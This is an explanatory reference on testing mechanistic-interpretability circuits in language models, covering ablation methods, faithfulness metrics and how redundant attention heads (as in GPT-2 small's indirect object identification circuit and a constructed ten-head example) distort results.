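# Testing circuits for faithfulness, completeness and minimality when components are redundant

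## Circuits, ablation and three kinds of redundancy

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of neural networks through their internal parts. Much of the work on language models looks for circuits. A circuit is a part of a network that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour, such as filling in the right name at the end of a sentence. Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by switching off everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour persists, or by switching off parts of it and checking whether the behaviour gets worse.

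These experiments are fairly easy to interpret when each part has its own job, but they can easily mislead when many parts share one. Suppose ten parts all promote the same answer. A few of them may be enough to produce it, so a proposed circuit can pass the first test even if it leaves out most of the mechanism. Removing any single part may barely change the output, so a part that is active on every prompt can seem to do nothing. How misleading the tests are depends on how the ten parts share the job.

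### Heads, MLP blocks and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to them. The residual stream at each token is the original vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat it as a communication channel that does no processing itself.

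Two kinds of component, attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, write to the stream. Attention heads move information from one token to another. At each position, a head forms a query and compares it with a key from every position up to that point. It then adds a mix of those positions' values to the stream, giving more weight to positions whose keys match the query more closely. MLP blocks work on each token separately. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) calls them feed-forward sublayers and describes them as two linear transformations with a non-linear function in between. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream at the last token into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

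Attention heads in the same layer run in parallel. Elhage and colleagues show that a layer's attention output is the sum of what its heads write individually, so a researcher can remove one head and leave the rest of the sum unchanged. Later layers, however, read the stream after the removal and respond to it through non-linear functions. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note on a Columbia University computer science page, makes this point against loose descriptions of the stream as linear. The effect of removing two heads together therefore need not equal the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

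GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has twelve layers, each with twelve heads and one MLP block. *MechRL* (2026), a paper on automated circuit discovery, represents it as a graph whose nodes are the 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. Each node has an edge to every later node, because every node writes to the residual stream and every later node reads from it. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports a total of 32,491 edges. This total follows if each head has three separate inputs (query, key and value) and the token embedding and the final output count as endpoints. The head inputs then receive 31,320 edges, the MLP blocks 1,014 and the output 157.

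In this picture, a circuit is a subgraph, meaning a chosen subset of the components. A component is any unit that a researcher can remove on its own, whether a head, an MLP block, or an edge between two of them.

### Indirect object identification

The best-known circuit in a language model performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it supplies the indirect object, "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied this circuit in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the network by its logit difference, the logit for the right name minus the logit for the wrong one.

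The logit difference averaged 3.56 over more than 100,000 sentences. Probabilities are exponential in the logits, so a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The network ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of cases, but it gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. Most of the remaining probability went to words other than the two names.

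The logit difference is unaffected by anything that raises both names' logits equally, such as a component that makes names in general more likely. It also suits the additive structure of a transformer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that each component's write to the residual stream adds or subtracts a definite amount of logit difference, apart from a normalisation step at the end. But the write's effect on the probability depends on the logits the other components have already produced.

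### What goes in place of a removed output

Ablating a component means replacing its output with a reference value, so that the output no longer carries information about the task. Researchers disagree about which value to use.

The simplest choice is to set a component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, and zero ablation removes that offset along with the information. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy in practice. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes zero as arbitrary but still uses it for the main experiments, then repeats them with another ablation method as a check.

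The other method, mean ablation, replaces the component's output with its average over a set of reference prompts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into an average part and a part that varies from prompt to prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the second. The result of mean ablation therefore depends on the choice of reference prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over ordinary IOI sentences would have kept the useful information that one name occurs twice. They also averaged within each template, since the same position can hold a verb in one template and a name in another.

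Resampling ablation replaces a component's output with the one it gave on a different prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer it, partly because the experimenter can choose exactly what differs between the two prompts and partly because it tends to keep the network's internal values closer to ones it normally produces. The result depends on the replacement prompt. If that prompt has three new names, the ablated head carries nothing about Mary or John. If it has the same names with the roles exchanged, so that Mary gives the drink, the ablated head raises the logit for "John" relative to "Mary", and ablating enough such heads makes the logit difference negative instead of near zero.

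There are rarer methods too, such as a constant tuned to do the least damage, or random noise added to the input.

A circuit's score can depend on the ablation method, so it means little unless the method is reported too. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits kept accuracies between 0.14 and 0.68 under mean ablation, but accuracy collapsed almost completely under zero ablation in the larger models. Accuracy also depended on whether nodes or edges were removed. In models with at least 410 million parameters, it stayed at 35–90% when whole nodes were zeroed but was at most 0.5% when individual edges were zeroed. Node-level ablation is more lenient because a node in the circuit keeps all its outgoing edges, including those not selected for the circuit. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that corrupting an IOI prompt with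 random noise identified a different set of important heads than replacing one name with the other.

### One score and four tests

Let M be the full model and C the circuit. For any subset S of the components, F(S) is the average task score when only the components in S run normally and all others are ablated. With the logit difference as the score,

F(S) = average over prompts of [logit of the right answer − logit of the wrong answer], with everything outside S ablated.

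For GPT-2 small on IOI, F(M) is 3.56. M∖K is the model with the set K ablated, and the complement of a circuit is everything in the model outside the circuit. Four tests are based on F.

A circuit is faithful if F(C) is close to F(M), meaning that the circuit alone behaves like the model. A component or set of components is necessary if ablating it in the otherwise intact model lowers the score. Completeness requires the circuit and the model to have similar scores after any subset K of the circuit is removed from both. The gap |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is the incompleteness score for K. Conditional minimality requires that each member of the circuit affects the score after some set K of other members is removed.

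Faithfulness, completeness and this conditional form of minimality come from the IOI study. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) use "minimality" differently in *Circuit Compositions*, where they encourage it by selecting the smallest candidate circuit. The two criteria differ when several components can replace one another.

### The 26 heads of the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. By their account, the circuit finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. They ablated only heads, so the MLP blocks ran normally in all their tests. A label such as 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both numbered from zero.

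| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | copy the first "John" onto the token after it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | signal at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | give the same signal by another route, using the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | turn the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject (S) |
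| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | write against the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | contribute little until the name movers are gone, then do part of their work |

The conference abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* gives 28 heads instead of 26, still in seven classes.

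This table shows redundancy throughout. Every class has at least two heads, and two classes, the duplicate token heads and the induction heads, detect the repeated name by different means. The backup name movers are the extreme case. A backup component contributes little until a researcher ablates another component, and Wang and colleagues found these eight only when they knocked out the name movers. This is an instance of self-repair, in which changes in later components recover part of an ablation's effect. The count of eight depends on a cut-off at a 2% effect on the logit difference, a choice Wang and colleagues call arbitrary. The negative heads also complicate the scoring, because ablating them can raise the score. A circuit that leaves out some helpful heads and all the negative ones may therefore match the full model by accident.

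### Ten heads and three ways to share the work

In a real network, nobody knows in advance what a test should find, so it is hard to tell when a result is misleading. The ten-head example avoids this problem because it is a small numerical model constructed for this reference, not taken from a trained network. All ten heads push towards the right answer, and an ablated head contributes nothing. The example has three versions, which differ only in how the heads combine.

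In the additive version, each head adds one unit of logit difference whatever the others do, so F(S) is the number of heads present. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, describe a similar case in real language models. They gave models of three to four billion parameters a list of sentences labelled with invented words such as "foo" and "bar", followed by a new sentence to label. No single head directly contributed more than 0.2 nats, which are units on the same natural-log scale as the logit difference. At least seven heads must therefore contribute to produce an answer with a margin of 1.3 nats.

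In the threshold vote, F(S) = 10 if at least 4 of the 10 heads are present, and 0 otherwise. Any four heads produce the full score, and the other six add nothing. The MLP blocks of GPT-2 small show a similar pattern on IOI. Wang and colleagues found that knocking out any one of the eleven blocks after the first had little effect, but knocking out all eleven lowered the logit difference to −1.1. They left the role of those blocks to future work, so whether the blocks perform the same function remains an open question.

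The backup version divides the ten heads into 5 primaries and 5 backups. With p primaries and b backups present,

F = 2p + 1.6 · min(5 − p, b).

Each primary adds 2. Each missing primary activates one backup, if any are left, and that backup adds 1.6. When all the primaries are present, the second term is zero, so the backups contribute nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates, where either input is enough, but they add that backups replace the lost effect only partly, and cite earlier work in which backups restored about 0.7 of it. In this version each backup restores 0.8 (1.6 out of 2), which is slightly more.

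All three versions score 10 when intact. They come apart as soon as heads are missing:

| Heads removed | Additive | Threshold vote | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One | 9 | 10 | 9.6 for a primary, 10 for a backup |
| Five | 5 | 10 | 8 to 10 |
| Six | 4 | 10 | 6.4 to 8 |
| Seven | 3 | 0 | 4.8 to 6 |
| Ten | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ranges in the last column run from the case in which the primaries go first to the case in which the backups do.

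How much a head contributes depends on which other heads are present, except in the additive version, where it always contributes 1. In the threshold vote, removing a head causes a drop of 10 if exactly four are left and no drop otherwise. In the backup version, removing one primary from the intact model causes a drop of 0.4, but removing the same primary after all five backups are gone causes a drop of 2. Removing a backup causes a drop of either 0 or 1.6. Someone who removed each head on its own from the intact model would see drops of 1, 0 and at most 0.4 in the three versions, and might well conclude that only the additive one has ten working heads.

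### How accuracy turns a sum into a vote

Some of what looks like a threshold in a network comes from the metric. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right answer gets the higher logit, so it depends only on the sign of the margin.

In the additive version, if the rest of the network leans towards the wrong answer by 3.5 on every prompt, perhaps because the wrong word is more common in general, the margin with n heads present is n − 3.5. That is 6.5 for ten heads, 0.5 for four and −0.5 for three, so accuracy is 100% with four or more heads and 0% with three or fewer. On a scale from 0 to 10, accuracy then matches the threshold vote exactly, although each head still adds one unit to the margin. Without the lean, the threshold would be a single head. On real prompts the lean varies, so accuracy falls over a range of n instead of dropping at one point.

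This matters for claims that a network has many different circuits for one task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) counts a circuit as faithful if its accuracy is no more than a small tolerance below the full model's, and calls circuits non-unique if two different ones qualify. By that standard, the additive model with the lean has 210 faithful circuits of four heads each. Each has a margin of 0.5, compared with 6.5 for the intact model, and all would fail a test based on logit difference. Readers can use the margins, but not this kind of accuracy result, to distinguish a true vote from a sum just above the threshold.

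Measurements on the unablated GPT-2 small show the same insensitivity. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeated the indirect object's name, which disrupts a procedure that relies on detecting the repeated name. The average logit difference fell by about two thirds, from 3.55 to 1.23, while accuracy fell by less than a quarter, from 99.3% to 76.6%.

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such a metric can miss a head that contributes substantially but doesn't push the total past the threshold, or give all the credit to the one head that happens to do so. They recommend continuous metrics for finding which components contribute, but accept accuracy for confirming a finished circuit, where the question may simply be whether the network still gets the answer right.

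## Testing whether the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour

An evaluator usually tests faithfulness first, since a circuit that cannot do the task alone is at best part of the mechanism. The test compares F(C), the score with everything outside the circuit ablated, with F(M), the score of the intact model. The evaluator must first make several choices about the set-up, some of which can turn a good score into a bad one. Redundancy causes a separate problem, because very different circuits can all pass under the same set-up.

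### Running the test

The evaluator first chooses the prompts, ideally including some that were not used to find the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a study of the Pythia family of open language models, used a search algorithm to build each circuit from 1,050 prompts and tested it on 225 others. The evaluator then chooses the metric, the reference value and the granularity (whether to ablate whole nodes or single edges).

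A circuit can also include a component at only some tokens. Wang and colleagues assigned each head in their circuit a position in the sentence and ablated the head at every other position. Their circuit contains 1.1% of the model's head-position pairs.

Researchers sometimes leave parts of the model outside the circuit running, as Wang and colleagues did with the MLP blocks. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) built circuits from features, which are directions in a network's activity identified by an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder. When testing circuits in Pythia-70m, they left all features of the embedding and the first layer running, because these mostly detect particular words. Their circuits therefore had to account only for what the later layers do.

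On each prompt, the evaluator runs the network and replaces the output of every component outside the circuit with its reference value. The circuit's components compute as usual from their inputs, including the replaced outputs.

### Gaps and ratios

The simplest comparison is the absolute gap:

|F(M) − F(C)|

The gap has the same units as the metric. A gap of 0.5 is small if the full model's logit difference is 10 and large if it is 1. To compare circuits across tasks, researchers often report the ratio F(C)/F(M) as the percentage of the score that the circuit recovers. This ratio makes sense only if a model with every component ablated would score about zero. Otherwise, the evaluator can subtract that baseline, written F(∅), from both scores:

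(F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses this version with mean ablation. The fully ablated model scores 0 and the intact model scores 1.

The baseline can change the ratio a lot. In the additive version of the ten-head example with a lean of 3.5 towards the wrong answer, four heads score 0.5, the intact model 6.5 and the fully ablated model −3.5. The simple ratio is 0.5/6.5, or 8%. The adjusted ratio, which subtracts the fully ablated model's score from both numbers, is 4/10, or 40%. The adjusted ratio is the better description because the circuit contains four of ten heads that contribute equally.

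The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the full model's. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, computed a percentage for each prompt and averaged those. This gave substantially higher figures for the same circuit, probably because the full model's logit difference is close to zero on some prompts. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 98%, while dividing first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average to 538%. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with percentages in the tens of thousands.

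In the same tests, the IOI circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues recommend looking at the worst case as well as the average.

### What each metric captures

The logit difference can show changes too small to flip an answer, which accuracy misses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) argues that the logit difference is the better measure of success for interventions meant to make a model choose the wrong name on IOI.

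However, the logit difference covers only the candidate answers. If a circuit lowered the logits for "Mary" and "John" by 5 each, the difference would stay the same, but the probability of "Mary" would drop from 49% to under 1%. The difference can also grow because the wrong answer's logit falls, even if the right answer's logit doesn't rise. This second problem especially concerns Heimersheim and Nanda because a corrupted prompt often makes the wrong answer likely already.

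The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full set of output probabilities. If P_M(t) and P_C(t) are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to token t, then

KL = sum over all tokens t of P_M(t) · ln(P_M(t) / P_C(t)).

This is zero only if the two distributions are identical. *MechRL* converts it into a score by dividing by KL_cut, the divergence with every edge ablated:

f = 1 − KL / KL_cut

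A perfect match gives f = 1, and no circuit can score higher, because a divergence is never negative. A circuit therefore scores lower if it favours the right answer too strongly or too weakly. It also scores lower if it gets the probabilities of unrelated words wrong, which may not matter to someone who only wants to know how the model chooses between two names.

When the model is very confident, KL can give a high score to a circuit that recovers less than half of the logit difference. Suppose the additive version of the ten-head example has only two possible outputs and the empty circuit favours neither. The intact model's margin of 10 gives the right answer a probability of 99.995%, and four heads with a margin of 4 still give it 98.2%. The divergence is 0.018, compared with 0.693 for the empty circuit, so f is 97%. Accuracy is 100%, but the four heads recover only 40% of the logit difference.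 The logit difference is therefore the better measure of how much of the mechanism the circuit contains, while KL and accuracy measure how well the circuit's output can stand in for the model's.

Some studies use the probability of the right answer instead. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Zhang and Nanda add that measuring probability can miss components that work against the right answer. If the answer's probability is already near zero, a component that lowers its logit barely changes that probability.

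Terminology also varies between papers. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses "faithfulness" only for the KL divergence and calls the circuit's accuracy "sufficiency", so readers need to check the formula before comparing the paper's results with the percentages in the IOI study.

### Many circuits with the same score

In the threshold vote, all 210 possible four-head circuits are 100% faithful. Two of them, heads 1 to 4 and heads 5 to 8, have no heads in common. A different metric would not distinguish them, because they produce the same output. Real models can also have many faithful circuits with little overlap. A perfect score shows that a circuit's four heads are enough, but gives no information about the other six.

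In the backup version, the test can give a high score to components that contribute nothing in the intact model. The five primaries alone score 10, which is correct in a sense, since the backups are not contributing. But the five backups alone score 5 × 1.6 = 8, or 80% of the intact model's score, because testing them alone removes the primaries, and this switches the backups on. The 80% therefore measures what the backups can do once the primaries are removed, not their contribution in the intact model, which is zero.

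Mixed circuits score even higher. A circuit with p primary heads and 5 − p backup heads scores 8 + 0.4p. Every one of the 252 possible five-head circuits therefore recovers at least 80%, and a random one recovers 90% on average.

Comparing the circuit with random ones of the same size can detect this, but in a real network it usually won't. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports such a comparison, in which every circuit beat 100 random sets with the same number of edges. The comparison would expose the redundancy in the ten-head example, where any four heads work equally well. But suppose those ten heads were among the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and the other 134 did nothing. A random set of four would then consist entirely of useful heads only about once in 82,000 draws. A circuit of four useful heads would therefore beat nearly every random set, even though 209 other sets were just as good.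 Beating random circuits shows that the circuit's components were a good choice, but not that they were the only good choice.

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, describe such a redundant circuit as sufficient but not necessary. Their experiments also show how much a powerful search can achieve. They trained a mask that keeps some of a model's parameters and sets the rest to zero, to find subnetworks that predict the next token from the current one alone. In Pythia 1B, the best subnetwork's surprise at each token had a 0.987 correlation with the surprise calculated from real word-pair statistics. The same search reached 0.896 in a randomly initialised Pythia 1B, and 0.986 when only the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back came from the trained model.

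A search can find a subset that performs a simple behaviour in a network that never learned it. Chang and Bergen acknowledge that their method might be too strong a probe, and they rely on further evidence, including the effect of removing the subnetwork. This is less of a concern for circuits made of heads, because choosing among 144 heads allows far less freedom than masking 805 million parameters.

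### Two circuits for indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues found a gap of 0.46 in logit difference between their 26-head circuit and the full model. The full model's logit difference is 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87% of it. For comparison, they also tested a "naive" circuit with half as many heads.

| | Full circuit | Naive circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | 3 |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | 4 |
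| Induction heads | 4 | 2 |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | 2 |
| Previous token heads | 2 | 2 |
| Backup name movers | 8 | 0 |
| Negative name movers | 2 | 0 |
| All heads | 26 | 13 |
| Gap to the full model | 0.46 | 0.1 |
| Gap as a share of 3.56 | 13% | 3% |

The naive circuit does better on this test, although it lacks 13 heads that Wang and colleagues had good reason to include. Omitting the backup heads hurts its performance little while the name movers are present, and omitting the negative heads probably helps enough to make up for the other helpful heads it lacks.

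The larger circuit includes both negative heads, but the test removes every head outside the circuit. Some of the removed heads presumably increase the logit difference in the intact model and partly offset the negative heads, so the score is too low without them.

Errors from omitting helpful and opposing heads can cancel. If the additive version also has two heads that each subtract one unit, the intact model scores 10 − 2 = 8. A circuit with nine of the helpful heads and both opposing ones scores 7, or 88%. A circuit with eight helpful heads and neither opposing one scores 8, or 100%, even though it omits four of the twelve heads and the first circuit omits only one. The absolute gap does not solve this, because the positive and negative contributions have already cancelled within F(C).

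### Ratios above 100%

In this example, a circuit with all ten helpful heads and neither opposing head scores 10 against the full model's 8, or 125%. Ratios above 100% often occur because the circuit leaves out components that lower the score. Such a circuit is incomplete, and its higher score doesn't mean it does anything useful better than the model.

Hanna and Mueller found an extreme case when they studied garden path sentences, which lead a reader to expect the wrong structure. For example, "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, if the bill is what the politician signed, or with "was", if the bill is the subject of a new clause. They measured the logit difference between the two continuations. A circuit of 65 features in Pythia-70m had a faithfulness of 3.48, so its effect on the logit difference was about three and a half times the full model's. For another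 type of garden path sentence, a circuit of 155 features scored only 0.20.

Hanna and Mueller attribute the 3.48 mainly to missing features that favour the comma. They had selected features by the absolute size of their effect, so the circuit already included the strong features favouring the comma. The missing ones must have been individually weak but numerous enough to matter together. When Hanna and Mueller lowered the cut-off to admit more features, the ratio slowly approached 1, with some reversals, and came close only once the circuit had many hundreds of features. Their formula may also have contributed to the high value, since it divides sentence by sentence before averaging and so gives great weight to sentences with a small denominator.

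Because of these reversals, adding correct components can temporarily make a circuit look less faithful. If a search stops at the first circuit with a ratio near 100%, that circuit may be missing two kinds of components whose effects happen to cancel out.

### How the set-up changes the score

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of circuits and found that each had used a different ablation procedure. They then retested the IOI circuit, varying whether they ablated nodes or edges, whether they used mean or resampling ablation, and whether they ablated the circuit's heads outside their assigned positions. The circuit's score ranged from below 0% to above 100% depending on the combination.

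Edge ablation gave much higher scores than node ablation. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically clear only for nodes. Scores were also consistently lower when the test did not distinguish between token positions.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit by its edges and token positions, so the test that best fits their hypothesis ablates edges and distinguishes between token positions. This test gave a median score well over 100%. The score also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean, and it was higher for sentences in which the repeated name comes first.

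Some of these results reflect the choice of reference value rather than noise or carelessness, because that value partly determines what the circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program that calculates what proportion of the tokens so far are the letter x. One edge in the network carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Resampling puts the same positions back, so the circuit works without that edge, but it needs the edge under zero ablation, which destroys the positions. Both results are correct because the two methods test different versions of the task.

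The same applies to IOI, where averaging activations over sentences with three unrelated names preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to select the right one. Under zero ablation, the circuit would also have to include the components that make the model produce a name.

The reference value also sets the baseline accuracy. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit in Pythia 2.8B that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean-ablating the whole model gave about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing. Resampling gave 0%, because the replacement prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and so supplied a wrong answer. A circuit that scored 33% would therefore be no better than the baseline under mean ablation, but would be an improvement on it under resampling.

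More recent models show the same dependence on the ablation method. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports circuits for completing the description of a Python function and tests them by resampling from a corrupted prompt. Under mean ablation, circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B had an accuracy of zero, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still reached 0.92. The paper suggests that sensitivity grows with the share of edges ablated. If so, the choice of method most affects the scores of the smallest circuits, which are the most attractive to interpret.

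### How extra edges let in redundant paths

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives the clearest measurement of the difference between nodes and edges. The task was to copy a token from earlier in the prompt. For example, after "A B C D", some unrelated tokens and then "A B C", the model should produce "D". The researchers ran a search algorithm on prompts with rarer and more common words and collected the edges it selected under all five conditions. They then tested this shared core in two ways.

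In the strict test, only the selected edges carried normal activity, and the core's accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62, depending on the model. In the lenient test, any node with at least one selected outgoing edge kept all its outgoing edges, and accuracy was between 0.51 and 0.99. Accuracy was 22 percentage points higher in the lenient test for the smallest model (70 million parameters) and 85 points higher for the largest (1.4 billion), where it rose from about 0.12 to about 0.97.

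The lenient test adds many edges. In the largest model's graph, 80,581 edges leave 409 nodes, an average of 197 per node, so selecting one edge can add almost 200 others.

These additions can complete paths that the circuit lacks. Suppose head A finds the token to copy, and either head B or head D can pass it on to the output. The selected edges are A→B and D→output. The circuit scores zero on the strict test because the route through B lacks B→output and the route through D lacks A→D. The lenient test keeps all of A's outgoing edges, including A→D, because A→B is in the circuit. The signal can then travel from A through D to the output, so the circuit appears to work although its own edges don't connect A to the output.

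Redundancy makes this more likely because it gives the signal more routes. A search algorithm has to keep only some of them and may keep different ones each time. The edges shared by several circuits can then include parts of many routes but too few complete routes. The researchers offer a similar explanation for why the core's strict score falls so sharply in larger models.

Keeping extra edges restores paths that the circuit left out, which can raise or lower the score. It raised the copying core's accuracy because the core lacked helpful paths. In the IOI tests by Miller and colleagues, the strict version gave the higher score. The median above 100% suggests that some edges outside the IOI circuit work against the right answer, so keeping them would lower the score.

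The 85-point difference applies to the shared core and would be much smaller for a complete circuit. Complete circuits in the largest model averaged 0.88 accuracy in the strict test, so a more lenient test could add at most 12 points. A lenient test is most likely to mislead when a circuit is partial, because it can make the circuit almost indistinguishable from a complete one. Miller and colleagues recommend that anyone who describes a circuit by its edges also test it by ablating edges.

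## Testing whether removing components hurts

A circuit that works alone may be only one of several that would, so an evaluator next removes components from the intact model and checks whether the score falls. If it does, researchers call those components necessary, but they use the word for three different experiments: removing one component, removing a group, and removing the whole circuit. These can give different results. In the threshold vote, removing any single head leaves the score unchanged, but removing any seven brings it to zero. Removing single heads or groups tests the circuit's parts, while removing the whole circuit shows whether the rest of the model can do the task.

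### Removing one head

The effect of removing a single component v is F(M) − F(M∖{v}). In the ten-head example, this effect is 10% of the score for an additive head, 4% for a primary head, and zero for a backup head or a head in the threshold vote.

The result for the primary is especially misleading, because the primary contributes 20% of the intact model's score. A component's direct effect is what it contributes to the output while everything else stays the same. Its total effect is how much the output changes when the component is removed and later components can respond. The primary has a direct effect of 2 and a total effect of 0.4, and an ordinary ablation measures only the total effect.

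Adding up the single-removal effects gives a rough check for redundancy. Removing all ten heads lowers the score by 10 in every version. The ten separate effects add up to 10 in the additive version, 2 in the backup version and 0 in the threshold vote. A sum well below the loss from removing all the components together suggests that they can replace one another, and a sum above it suggests that they depend on one another. For example, if three components must all work to produce a score of 10, removing any one lowers the score by 10, and the effects add up to 30. A real network can contain both arrangements, which can offset each other in the sum, so a sum that matches the joint loss doesn't prove that the components' contributions simply add.

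If removing a component has no effect, that shows only that the rest of the model can do the task without it. A large effect is stronger evidence that the component matters, but its role may not be specific to the task. In the IOI study, the first MLP block was the only one whose removal alone seriously hurt performance. Every later component can read that block's output, so removing it may damage much more than the choice between two names.

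### Cut-offs and gradient estimates

Some circuit searches keep a component only if removing it lowers the score by more than a set amount. With a cut-off of 5% of the full score, such a search would keep all ten heads in the additive version and none in the other two, although all three models depend entirely on these heads. Lowering the cut-off to 2% would keep the five primaries but not the backups, and no positive cut-off would keep any head in the threshold vote.

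Even additive components can fail this test if there are enough of them. If a hundred heads contributed 0.1 each to a score of 10, removing any one of them would lower the score by 1%, and a 2% cut-off would discard them all. This is a risk for circuits made of many weak heads, like the one Gao and Gao found.

A search can avoid an empty result by removing components one at a time without putting them back. In the threshold vote, the first six removals don't affect performance, but the seventh would eliminate it, so the search ends with four heads. Which four it keeps depends on the order of removal.

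ACDC, an algorithm that Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, works this way. It goes through the edges from the output backwards and deletes each one whose removal changes the model's output distribution by less than a threshold. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports repeated runs on IOI that differed only in the order ACDC visited heads within a layer. This order doesn't affect the model's computation, because those heads run in parallel. With resampling ablation, the circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in every circuit, and 608 appeared in at least one. Redundancy would produce this pattern, although some variation may come from edges with effects close to the threshold.

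Removing edges one at a time is slow in a graph with tens of thousands of them, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. A gradient measures how fast the score changes when a component's output changes slightly. Multiplying it by the change an ablation would make to that output estimates the ablation's effect on the score. Edge attribution patching (EAP) does this for all edges with two forward passes and one backward pass.

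These estimates have the same weakness as single removals, because they describe how the intact model responds to small changes. Suppose the threshold vote has a steep but smooth curve instead of a sudden jump:

F(n) = 10 / (1 + e^(−2(n − 3.5)))

The slope is about 3.9 per head when four heads are present (n = 4), but only about 0.00005 when all ten are (n = 10). With ten heads the output is saturated, meaning that small changes in the input barely affect it, so every head gets an estimate close to zero.

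The metric can cause saturation even when the components simply add. In the additive version, each head has a gradient of 1 if the score is the logit difference. If the score is the probability p of choosing the right answer over the wrong one, the gradient with respect to the margin is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a margin of zero and about 0.00005 at a margin of 10. Switching to the logit difference solves this problem, but it doesn't help with the threshold vote, where the logit difference itself is flat. Zhang, Dong and colleagues designed a variant of EAP called EAP-GP (2025) to reduce the effect of saturation.

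For a primary in the backup version, the gradient estimate depends on how the backups respond. If they compensate proportionally when the primary is slightly weakened, the estimate is 0.4, the same as for full removal. If they compensate only when the primary is completely removed, the estimate is 2.

### How the backup name movers came to light

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in the IOI circuit by removing the three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) as a group. They had already identified the name movers with path patching, which replaces a head's output with its output on another prompt, but only along chosen routes through the model. They chose the routes to the model's output that bypass all other heads, so they measured something close to each head's direct effect. The three name movers had the largest positive direct effects.

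Most classes in the circuit had several similar heads, so Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any others. The logit difference fell by only 5%, to about 3.4. They then repeated the path patching with the name movers removed, and heads that had contributed little before were now the main contributors. They used the term "backup name movers" for the eight heads that had an effect above 2% and did not already belong to another class.

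These eight heads behave in several different ways. Four behave much like name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both. One attends mainly to the first "John" and copies it, which on its own would favour the wrong answer. The remaining head, 9.7, attends to the second "John". Wang and colleagues describe this head in the main text as copying that name and in the appendix as writing against it.

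Two of the eight heads labelled as backups, 9.0 and 9.7, cannot have responded to the removal of the name movers. They are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and one layer before 10.0, so removing the name movers changes neither their input nor their output. Their measured effect on the logits can still change, because later MLP blocks and the final normalisation act on that output. But they are not backups in the sense of heads that become active when others are removed.

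Some of the recovery also came from the two negative name movers, which normally reduce the logit difference. After the removal, they reduced it less, and one of them, 10.7, began to increase it. Attributing the whole recovery to the backups would therefore overestimate how much they compensated for the removed name movers.

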